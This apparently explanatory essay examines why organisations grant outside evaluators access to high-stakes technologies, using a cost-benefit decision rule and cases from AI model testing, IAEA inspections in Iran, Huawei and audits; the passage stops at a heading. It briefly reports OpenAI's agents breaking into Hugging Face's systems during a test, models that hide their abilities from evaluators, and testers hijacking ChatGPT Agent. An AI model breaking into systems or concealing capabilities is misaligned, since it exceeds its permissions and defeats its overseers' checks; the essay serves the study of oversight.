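# Why organisations let outside evaluators examine high-stakes technologies

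## What access is and how a host decides to grant it

External evaluation is the examination of a technology by people who do not work for the organisation that controls it. International inspectors examine nuclear plants, regulators examine new airliners, and a few institutes and nonprofits now examine the most capable AI models. The owner of such a technology holds most of the evidence on how dangerous it is, so outsiders can check very little unless the owner gives them access. Some owners do, some refuse, and many give only partial access.

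Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced AI models before their release but needs the developers' agreement to do so. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to some US organisations. The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

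Iran is a harder case. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, and again after a new war began in February 2026. Iran has since kept the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, out of all of them. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it estimates could yield up to ten weapons if enriched further. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until Iran's conditions are met and the war is permanently over. He added that the agency probably wanted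 to find out how well American weapons had worked.

A *host* is the company or state, such as Anthropic or Iran, that controls the technology and decides whether to let evaluators in. An *external evaluator* is a person or body outside the host that examines its technology or practices and reaches its own findings. The IAEA is one, and so is a private firm that the host picks and pays, though the firm's findings deserve more suspicion. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the firms they audit. *Access* is what the host lets the evaluator see, test, copy or ask, for how long and on what terms. *Depth of access* is how far that access reaches. An evaluator with shallow access to an AI model can only type questions and read the answers, while one with deep access can study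 the model's internals, read the developer's documents, talk to its staff and visit its sites.

### Voluntary, conditional and required access

Access is voluntary when the host has no obligation to grant it. The British institute's tests are voluntary, and so is the US government's scheme for testing how well AI models can hack, which the White House finalised in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

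Access is conditional when the host grants it in return for a benefit and withholds it otherwise. Aircraft certification works roughly this way. A maker that refused to show regulators its design would get no certificate, and without one it could not sell the aircraft to airlines.

Some access is required by law or treaty, and a host that refuses it is in breach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Even when access is legally required, the evaluator need not be a government official. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly American. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

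These categories overlap. A state may choose whether to sign the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens the IAEA's rights to information and sites, but the agreement is binding once in force. AI developers may also choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which then commits them to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Iran's foreign ministry maintains that Iran still meets its obligations under the IAEA's rules, while its deputy minister demands something in return for entry. A duty to grant access affects a host's decision only through what happens to hosts that ignore it.

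### The decision rule

Whatever the legal form, a host can weigh a request for access with the same sum. It grants access when

**M + p·g − (1 − p)·b − s − c ≥ −r**

where:

- M is the material benefit: money, supplies, market entry, insurance, legal protection or expertise that the host gains by granting access, or a loss of that kind that it avoids.
- p is the host's own probability that the evaluators will report a clean finding.
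- g is the reputational gain from a clean finding, meaning an improvement in what outsiders believe about the host's safety or honesty.
- b is the loss from a bad finding.
- s is the expected loss from leaked secrets.
- c is the cost of hosting, such as staff time and delay.
- r is whatever else it costs to refuse: suspicion, censure, a low rating, any penalty that M does not already include.

The left side is the expected value of granting access, and the right side is the value of refusing it. Most of the terms appear in the literature on AI evaluation under other names. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list two benefits to a company that gives evaluators more access: better evaluations, which draw on expertise the company may lack (part of M), and more trust from governments, customers and the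 public (g). They also list three drawbacks: leaks of security information and intellectual property (s), strain on staff (c), and reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public (b). They say much less about p, although the decision depends heavily on it.

This example uses M = 10, g = 20, b = 100, s = 5, c = 2 and r = 0, which are illustrative values, not measurements.

| Host's probability of a clean finding | Sum | Decision |
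|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 10 + 18 − 10 − 5 − 2 = +11 | Grants access |
| p = 0.75 | 10 + 15 − 25 − 5 − 2 = −7 | Refuses, unless refusing costs at least 7 |

With these values the left side simplifies to 120p − 97, so the host's decision changes at a p of about 0.81. In general, the break-even probability is (b + s + c − M − r) / (g + b).

The host in the second row thinks a clean result is three times as likely as a bad one, but it still refuses because a bad finding would hurt it five times as much as a good one would help. If the two effects were equal, at 20 each, the break-even probability would drop to about 0.43 and this host would agree. A refusal is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a host expects to fail. Hosts with a low p refuse more often than hosts with a high one, but the strength of that evidence depends on the other terms, which outsiders can rarely see.

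M and r add together. A reward of 7 for agreeing and a penalty of 7 for refusing have the same effect on the decision, and a penalty the host escapes by agreeing can be counted in either term, but not both. Legal duties enter the decision as penalties for refusing. If that penalty is 97, even a host that is certain of a bad finding lets the evaluators in. If the penalty is small or nobody enforces it, the legal duty adds some paperwork but access is still effectively voluntary.

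Outsiders have some control over r, but using it has drawbacks. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, asks in a post on the forum LessWrong whether an assessor should give bad scores to developers that withhold access or just make its best guess. If the assessor guesses, any developer doing worse than outsiders would expect is better off staying quiet. But punitive scores mean that readers can't take the ratings at face value, and the developer can tell its employees that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. Something like this happened when AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security because it disclosed so little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

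The White House's request did not change p, because it altered nothing about Anthropic's model. It lowered M, because sharing the model with Britain now meant defying the company's own government. Anthropic appears to have complied, though its stated reason fits other explanations too.

Nearly every term applies to Iran. Gharibabadi's conditions demand a larger M. His suspicion about American weapons belongs under s. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran has also cited security concerns and the US reward for nuclear information, which belong under s too. The missing uranium might mean that p is very low, but a state that had done nothing forbidden with the material could still fear that an inspector's report would guide the next air strike. Censure by four Western governments, which accused Iran of "stonewalling", is part of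 r, and so far it has not been enough. We can't tell these explanations apart from one refusal. We would need to compare many hosts that differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

The rule also treats a company or state as a single decision-maker with consistent estimates, though its safety and sales teams may hold quite different values of p. It classes every finding as clean or bad, though most real reports fall somewhere in between. It is still useful for working out which term would have to change to alter the decision.

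### Access by degrees

In practice, hosts usually choose among several options, though the discussion so far has treated the decision as yes or no. Charnock and colleagues list the options for AI models, separating three things a developer can give: access to the model itself, information about it, and time.

Access to the model is graded on a scale borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access covers the whole system, including its activations (the values inside the network as it computes) and its gradients (which show how a change to each internal setting would change the result). Three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine these grades of model access with amounts of information.

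| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries and answers; the model's written-out reasoning; versions from different points in training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities it assigns to them; the safety filters' responses | Full activations and gradients; further training towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the safety filters |
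| Training data | Topics left out, dual-use topics left in, areas that safety training covered | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer curated them |
| Deployment | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
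| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At AL1 an evaluator will likely find only the obvious problems, because no one can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 suits minor updates and low-risk models. At AL2 the evaluator can see directly how likely the model is to give a certain answer, instead of estimating this by asking the same question many times, as it would have to at AL1. It can also train the model further to draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss. AL3 gives the best chance of catching a model that hides its abilities, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it when the decision to release depends on the result.

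In January 2026 they judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, and wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Even the 20 days in the bottom row were longer than evaluators usually got at the time. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

Papers differ on what these labels cover. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count further training of the model as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues, who also include Casper, class most of it as grey-box. The public therefore learns little from a developer's announcement of "grey-box access" unless the developer lists what the evaluators could do. The three levels also leave out most of what happens around the model. For example, no row of the table covers watching how staff respond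 to a warning, which an *embedded evaluator* can do by working inside a developer with access close to that of an employee.

Deeper access changes nearly every term in the rule. It makes secrets easier to leak, because a skilled evaluator can use the probabilities exposed at AL2 to work out details of a model's size and design. It also takes more staff time to host. Whether p rises or falls depends on what flaws there are to find, because a deeper evaluation produces fewer false alarms but also misses fewer real flaws.

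Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shallow evaluation wrongly flags 5% of sound models and misses 60% of real flaws, while a deep one wrongly flags 1% and misses 10%. One developer puts the chance of a serious flaw in its model at 2%, and another puts it at 30%. The other values are the same as in the worked example.

| Developer's own estimate of a flaw | Shallow evaluation | Deep evaluation |
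|---|---|---|
| 2% | p = 0.94, total +16.2 | p = 0.97, total +19.7 |
| 30% | p = 0.85, total +4.4 | p = 0.72, total −10.2 |

The confident developer would accept either evaluation but prefers the deep one. The worried developer accepts the shallow evaluation, gains credit if it finds no flaw, and refuses the deep one, which would probably expose the flaw. Outsiders who see only that both developers passed a shallow evaluation can't tell which one is worried. If the expected loss from leaks rose from 5 to 10, the confident developer would also prefer the shallow evaluation, so refusing the deep one doesn't prove that a developer is worried.

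When no law requires an outside assessment, the access companies grant is mostly shallow. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often accept such voluntary assessments, and infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. But the companies' choice shows only that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for shallow access. It is little evidence about deeper access.

A company can also give deep access on one dimension and shallow access on another, as Charnock and colleagues note, sometimes for good reason. If it worries about its training secrets, for instance, it can offer more access to the model and less to the paperwork. The same freedom lets a host choose the dimension on which it looks best. Iran, for example, admits inspectors to Bushehr. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds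 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but complains that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Evaluators also negotiate access gradually. In its November report, the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

When evaluators get access can matter as much as how much they get. Until recently, outside testers often saw an AI model only in its final form, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no examination of the finished model could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest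 in this conclusion, since it evaluates models for a living and wants the deeper access it recommends. But its point about timing holds regardless, because a developer could have honestly passed every pre-release test without the evaluators learning about the break-in.

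## Material benefits: what hosts receive in return for access

Giving outsiders access has drawbacks for a host, so it usually wants something in return. The most direct return is a material benefit (M in the decision rule). A supplier may offer reactor fuel, a buyer a contract, or a bank a loan, but only to hosts that accept inspection. The host then weighs that benefit against the drawbacks of being inspected.

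M includes only what the host would lose by refusing. In the earlier invented example, the host loses 100 from a bad finding, gains 20 from a clean one, and loses 7 from leaks and hosting together. Suppose a state wants a reactor worth 50 to it, and the only supplier insists on inspection. The state agrees if it thinks the chance of a clean finding is at least 0.475. Then a second supplier offers a reactor worth 45 without requiring inspection. Accepting inspection now gains the state only an extra 5 in reactor value, so the break-even probability rises to 0.85. A state that put the chance of a clean finding at 0.75 would have agreed before the second offer but refuses after it, even though the first supplier's terms haven't changed.

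A host's decision also depends on whether it receives the benefit for accepting inspection or only for passing. If the sole supplier delivers the reactor only after a clean finding, the reactor's expected value to the state falls from 50 to p times 50, and the state's break-even probability rises from 0.475 to about 0.63. Rewards for passing give hosts a reason to fix their faults, but they also deter hosts that doubt they would pass, which are often the ones outsiders most want to examine.

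### Reactors and technical help for states

States have accepted inspection in return for nuclear technology since the 1950s. The IAEA opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody turned it into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, wrote the exchange into law. Its members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover the exports. The treaty also promises its members help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

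Early nuclear suppliers did not always require inspections in return. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections, and it used plutonium from the reactor in its nuclear test of 1974. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 agreed to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, including those that used no imports. Some exporters ask for more. Australia, for instance, sells uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they have also adopted the Additional Protocol.

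An agreement among suppliers to export only to countries that open all their nuclear facilities to inspection works only while the suppliers keep to it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from this condition. India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, kept inspectors out of the rest, and regained the right to buy foreign fuel and reactors. China went on building reactors for Pakistan at Chashma, arguing that an older contract covered them. Inspectors can visit those reactors but have no right to see Pakistan's weapons facilities. Both countries could import reactors while keeping their weapons, so the offer of civilian supply gave them little reason to open all their facilities.

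North Korea shows how hard it is to time such a trade. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. The reactors were never delivered, and North Korea did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and it refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites. Under a second, staged bargain in 1994, North Korea would freeze its known plutonium facilities and receive fuel oil while an American-led consortium built two reactors. It would have to open its nuclear history to full inspection before the key reactor components arrived. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, well before that point. Each side had feared delivering its side of the bargain first, and the staged design meant that North Korea received years of fuel oil without ever allowing the most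 important access, full inspection of its nuclear history.

Technical help is a smaller inducement than a reactor, and the IAEA attaches weaker conditions to it. The agency trains staff and supplies equipment through its technical cooperation programme, much of it for medicine, farming and water management. The programme is open to IAEA members generally, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state can therefore receive help without accepting inspection of all its nuclear activities. The agency can also withdraw help. In 2007 it cut 22 of its 55 projects involving Iran after the Security Council imposed sanctions. The lost projects were worth very little compared with an enrichment programme, and Iran kept enriching uranium.

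Worse, the assistance itself may help a state towards a bomb. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972 and separated those related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes that runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. It found that states that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, after controlling for other known causes. Fuel-cycle knowledge makes a weapons programme cheaper, and safeguards do not take that knowledge away from the people who have learned it.

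A rival explanation for the finding is that governments asked for fuel-cycle help because they already wanted a bomb. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because nobody outside a government observes its ambition directly. The result also depends heavily on a handful of cases, since very few states have sought nuclear weapons.

Research on larger civilian programmes is divided. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between states raised the likelihood of weapons programmes, especially among states facing military threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Miller argues that a power programme adds technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and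 sanctions more damaging. That fits the decision rule, because a state that depends on foreign fuel has a large M to lose every year, whereas a state that has finished its training course has already received the benefit. If Miller is right, suppliers have more influence when they provide a benefit they can later withhold than when they deliver it all at the start.

### Nuclear operators and their insurer

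American nuclear operators accept far more intrusive inspection than the law requires, partly because of insurance. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which is separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator whose inspections are compulsory.

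An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff borrowed from other companies' plants, who spend roughly two weeks watching the operators work, interviewing staff and reading maintenance records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It tells the company's chief executive the result and does not publish it.

The rating affects the company's finances through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own. The regulator requires every operator to carry enough property insurance to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor, and the mutual is the industry's main source of that cover. It makes INPO membership a condition of insurance and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. INPO's inspections are legally voluntary, but an operator that refused them would have trouble getting insurance, and without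 insurance it would be in breach of its licence.

This arrangement rewards operators both for accepting inspection and for performing well. Members are insured even if their plant has a poor rating, and a better rating lowers the premium. Because one bad visit won't leave an operator uninsured, even a worried operator has reason to let the team in.

It is hard to say how much of INPO's influence comes from the premiums. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, puts much more weight on pressure among the chief executives, who learn one another's ratings and know that an accident at any plant could close them all. Even that pressure had limits, since INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change much. INPO's criticism of the company's management helped to force out its leaders only after the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987, having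 learned that operators had slept on duty. The utilities of 1979 also held regional monopolies, so, unlike companies in most industries, they gave little away to competitors by showing a plant to another company's engineers.

### Huawei's code and the British market

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, let its source code be examined in return for access to the British market. It had begun supplying BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, in 2005, and for five years it did so without allowing this kind of examination. As its equipment spread through British networks, the government grew more worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei agreed with the government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford.

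Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who could read the source code of products sold in Britain and search it for weaknesses. But they held high-level British security clearances and worked under the technical direction of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and later of its cyber security arm. After a parliamentary committee questioned whether Huawei employees could be independent of the company, the government set up an oversight board in 2014 that published a report every year.

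The early reports were reassuring, but the 2018 report said the centre could not confirm that the code Huawei gave it was the code running in British networks. To check, the staff would have had to build the software from the source and get a result equivalent to Huawei's, and Huawei's build process was too disorderly to allow it. In 2019 the board reported no material progress. The centre had found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in one mobile base station product. They came from four different versions, some of them old and with publicly known flaws. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The British cyber security agency blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

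Huawei had promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion on its software engineering, and it opened centres in Bonn and Brussels where customers could examine its products. It evidently still thought that offering access was worthwhile, and for a while it was. In January 2020, even after two damaging reports, the British government let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. Six months later, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment it built with replacements.

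Access helped Huawei keep a market for about a decade, but it stopped helping when the buyer's decision came to depend on a question that no inspection could settle. A host that grants access to win customers is relying on evaluators being able to check what worries those customers. It also exposes flaws that uninspected rivals can keep private. No similar centre examined the code of Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main competitors, so the public learned in detail how messy Huawei's software was but could not compare it with theirs.

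### Audits and the price of credit

The clearest measurements of what organisations gain by granting access come from ordinary company accounts. American law doesn't generally require private companies to have their accounts audited. An accountant can instead compile the figures without checking them, or review them with some questions and comparisons. An audit, which is the most expensive option and gives the accountant the most access, checks the figures against outside evidence such as bank confirmations and stock counts.

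*The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a large proprietary database of privately held American firms and found that audited firms paid about 0.69 percentage points less interest on their debt than comparable unaudited firms. For a company that owes $10 million, that is $69,000 a year. If an audit cost an extra $30,000 (a hypothetical figure), it would pay for itself once the company owed about $4.3 million. A company with less debt would sensibly refuse the audit, even if it had nothing to hide.

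Firms that choose audits may already be safer borrowers (a selection effect). Minnis adjusted for the firm characteristics he could observe. He also found that lenders gave more weight to audited figures when setting interest rates, and that audited accounts predicted future cash flows better, which suggests how the audit itself might matter. Lenders would have less reason to rely more on audited figures if they were only rewarding the kind of firm that buys audits.

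In 2004, Britain exempted many more small companies from compulsory audits, which helps to separate the effect of being audited from the effect of choosing to be. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) compares companies that kept their audits with companies that dropped them. Those that kept them tended to receive better credit ratings afterwards, although they had been audited all along, while those that dropped them tended to receive worse ones. Companies were therefore rewarded partly for accepting an audit they could have refused, a benefit that disappears when audits are compulsory for everyone.

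### Expertise and regulation forestalled

Some hosts invite evaluators for their expertise. Since 1982 the IAEA has sent teams of experienced operators to review safety at nuclear power plants whose governments invite them, and a country with one or two reactors may have few such people of its own. Researchers at Imperial College London found the same motive among British defence and security bodies, which seek outside checks on AI partly because they lack the skills and staff to check suppliers' claims themselves. However, those bodies mostly buy AI from others. The leading developers employ many of the people who best understand their models, so they have less to learn from a general examination.

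AI companies lack knowledge that governments keep secret. A company can hire a good hacker, but it can't lawfully gain access to classified nuclear weapons research by hiring. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, on a filter that distinguishes dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Outsiders also sometimes find flaws that insiders missed. The same year, OpenAI reported that government testers had combined two previously unknown flaws to hijack its ChatGPT Agent, and that it fixed them within one business day. For a host that intends to fix its faults anyway, such a finding is partly a material benefit, even though it would be bad news if published.

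Granting access can also help a host avoid a law that would require more. The evidence that companies act on this motive is indirect. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that American factories' toxic emissions fell faster around 1990 in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They took this to mean that companies were trying to forestall regulation where it was most likely. Their data concern pollution, not inspection, but a company deciding whether to grant access would make much the same calculation.

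This benefit goes to the whole industry, so each company has less reason to provide it. Suppose six companies face a law that would cost each of them 60, and each company that opens itself to inspectors, at a cost of 10, lowers the chance of the law by ten percentage points. One company's openness saves the six together an expected 36 but saves that company only 6, less than the 10 it spends, so each would rather leave it to the others. An agreement that all of them sign at once avoids this problem. In September 2026 President Trump said that leading technology executives had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports. The accord includes an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

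Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight. This is consistent with accepting some scrutiny to avoid more, though they may also have wanted the auditor for its own sake. The accord does not protect them from state regulation. The day after Trump announced the accord, California's governor signed new AI laws and complained about the lack of federal ones.

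### What AI developers are offered

Proposals to reward AI developers for outside evaluation are mostly modelled on the cases above. Developers would get cheaper insurance, government contracts or protection in court. As of late 2026, each of these rewards exists only in a weak form or on paper.

Demand for evaluation is low for now. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, names regulation, liability and market expectations as the forces that create demand for independent checks. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, lists the report's reasons why these forces have created so little demand: organisations underrate the risks, they often don't know that they could hire an outside evaluator, many are waiting for the law to settle, and developers worry about exposing their secrets and have their own testers.

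Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports a poll on how to raise demand for assurance, taken at a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as incident reporting. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection. People who attend such workshops often sell or study evaluations, so it is unsurprising that they favoured a law that would bring them customers. But they also know the market, and they don't seem to expect insurers to create much demand.

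Insurance is the proposed benefit with the best precedent. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has reason to find out how careful its customer is, and it can refuse cover or charge more if the customer won't tell it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this reduces harm overall. Insurance also makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents, so the insurer's checks must prevent more harm than that carelessness causes. Insurers have sometimes managed this by auditing customers and enforcing safety codes, but at other times they have undercharged to win business, or taught customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

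Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer but probably won't unless governments require it. He recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes, but not routine claims, from a specialised insurer that the major developers would ideally own together. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers that a single company sets up to insure only itself. The result would look a lot like the nuclear operators' mutual. He explains that developers would not set up such an insurer unprompted, because they are racing for market share and because a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against losses larger than that. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he notes that it did not fund the research.

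The insurance that AI companies can already buy gives them little reason to admit outside evaluators. Wahl, whose employer Armilla insures AI, reports that most policies are still "silent", meaning that they don't mention AI and so may cover its accidents by default. A customer with such a policy may already be covered without any inspection. Insurers are now adding exclusions, which could remove that cover. But *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes insurers as still struggling to quantify AI risk, and an insurer that can't price a risk can't offer a sensible discount for reducing it. Partnership on AI likewise notes that insurers need better evaluations before they can reward them, so insurance is "not a ready-made lever".

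Some dedicated AI insurance policies exist. A post from the Institute for Law and AI, whose author works for one of the companies it names, lists four start-ups that sell AI cover or help to price it, alongside a few specialist insurers. Armilla sells liability insurance to businesses that use AI and performance warranties for vendors that build and sell it. These products can make it worthwhile to have a bank's chatbot evaluated, but they are far from leading a frontier developer to admit evaluators in order to insure against a catastrophe.

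Government purchasing is a simpler exchange because the buyer can write inspection into the contract. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketch a scheme in which federal agencies could buy only from developers whose security an outside assessor had checked. It would extend a programme that already works this way for cloud computing services. A developer that did not want federal business could ignore the scheme, and Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict terms would drive developers away. They expect an industry-run certificate to create even weaker incentives, since a company that stayed out would risk little more than its reputation.

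*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. It recommends that government contracts require explicit insurance for AI risks as well, which would give developers a reason to approach insurers. These are still only recommendations, and their effect would depend on whether a government would go without a leading model when its developer refused the terms. A government that thinks it is in a race with China might not do so for long.

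Legal protection is the material benefit that has progressed furthest, but it lost most of its value in the process. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If someone sued over harm caused by such a model, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have been a large material benefit, conditional on passing certification. Wahl, who describes the proposal as a full exemption from liability, reports that Partnership on AI questioned whether such protection would share the risk fairly between developers and the public while the science of evaluation is so immature.

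The governor signed a much weaker text in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

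An audit could also hurt the developer. A companion law requires audit reports to set out remedies for any deficiencies the auditor finds. If the developer does not fix one and it later injures someone, the injured person's lawyer could try to use the report against the developer. The presumption in the earlier bill might have been worth that risk to a developer unsure of its model. The enacted wording offers less in return and will mostly attract developers who already expect to pass. Developers cannot yet hire a state-designated auditor, because California has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria.

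## What a clean inspection does for reputation

Unlike a reward from a buyer or an insurer, a better reputation can't be promised to a host in writing, because outsiders decide for themselves what to make of an inspection or a refusal. Hosts still have reason to care about those judgements. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect AI companies known for safety to attract talented staff and customers more easily, though they didn't measure this. How much a clean finding helps a host (g in the decision rule) and how much a bad one harms it (b) depend on what outsiders believed beforehand.

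### Why silence looks bad

The classic argument for openness comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In a simple example, many hosts have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, outsiders value each of them at the average, 50, so every host above 50 would rather prove its quality. The hosts that remain silent now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 prefer to disclose too. The average of the silent hosts then falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst host has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. It happens without any law forcing disclosure, because outsiders correctly assume that a host with good news would have shared it.

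Plenty of real hosts keep quiet, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must often fail. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose that proving its quality costs a host c, in fees or in secrets given away, and let T be the quality at which a host is indifferent between showing and staying silent. If that host shows, it ends up with T − c. If it stays silent, outsiders value it at the average of all the hosts below T, which is T/2 when quality is evenly spread. Setting the two equal gives

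**T − c = T/2, so T = 2c**

A host shows its quality only if that quality is more than twice the cost of showing it. With a cost of 10, hosts below 20 stay silent and outsiders value them at 10. A host of quality 25 shows it and keeps 15 after the cost. A host of quality 15 would keep only 5, so it stays silent and accepts being undervalued at 10. At a cost of 50 or more, no host would show its quality. Outsiders in this model still think less of a host that stays silent, but they no longer assume its quality is the lowest possible.

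Hosts as a group gain nothing from disclosure. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that it leaves the average valuation unchanged. In the example, a fifth of hosts are valued at 10 and the rest average 60, which makes 50 overall, the same as if no host had disclosed. But four fifths of them have paid 10 each. Hosts would be better off on average if they could all commit to saying nothing, although outsiders then couldn't tell which hosts to avoid.

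Dye (1985) dropped another assumption, that outsiders know the host has results to show. If one host in five has never tested its technology and can't prove that it hasn't, hosts with bad results can pass as untested. With quality spread from 0 to 100, hosts with results below about 31 stay silent even though showing them is free. If half of all hosts are untested, the cutoff rises to about 41. This matters for new technologies because a developer can often truthfully claim that nobody has yet run a thorough test.

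### Agreeing before the result is known

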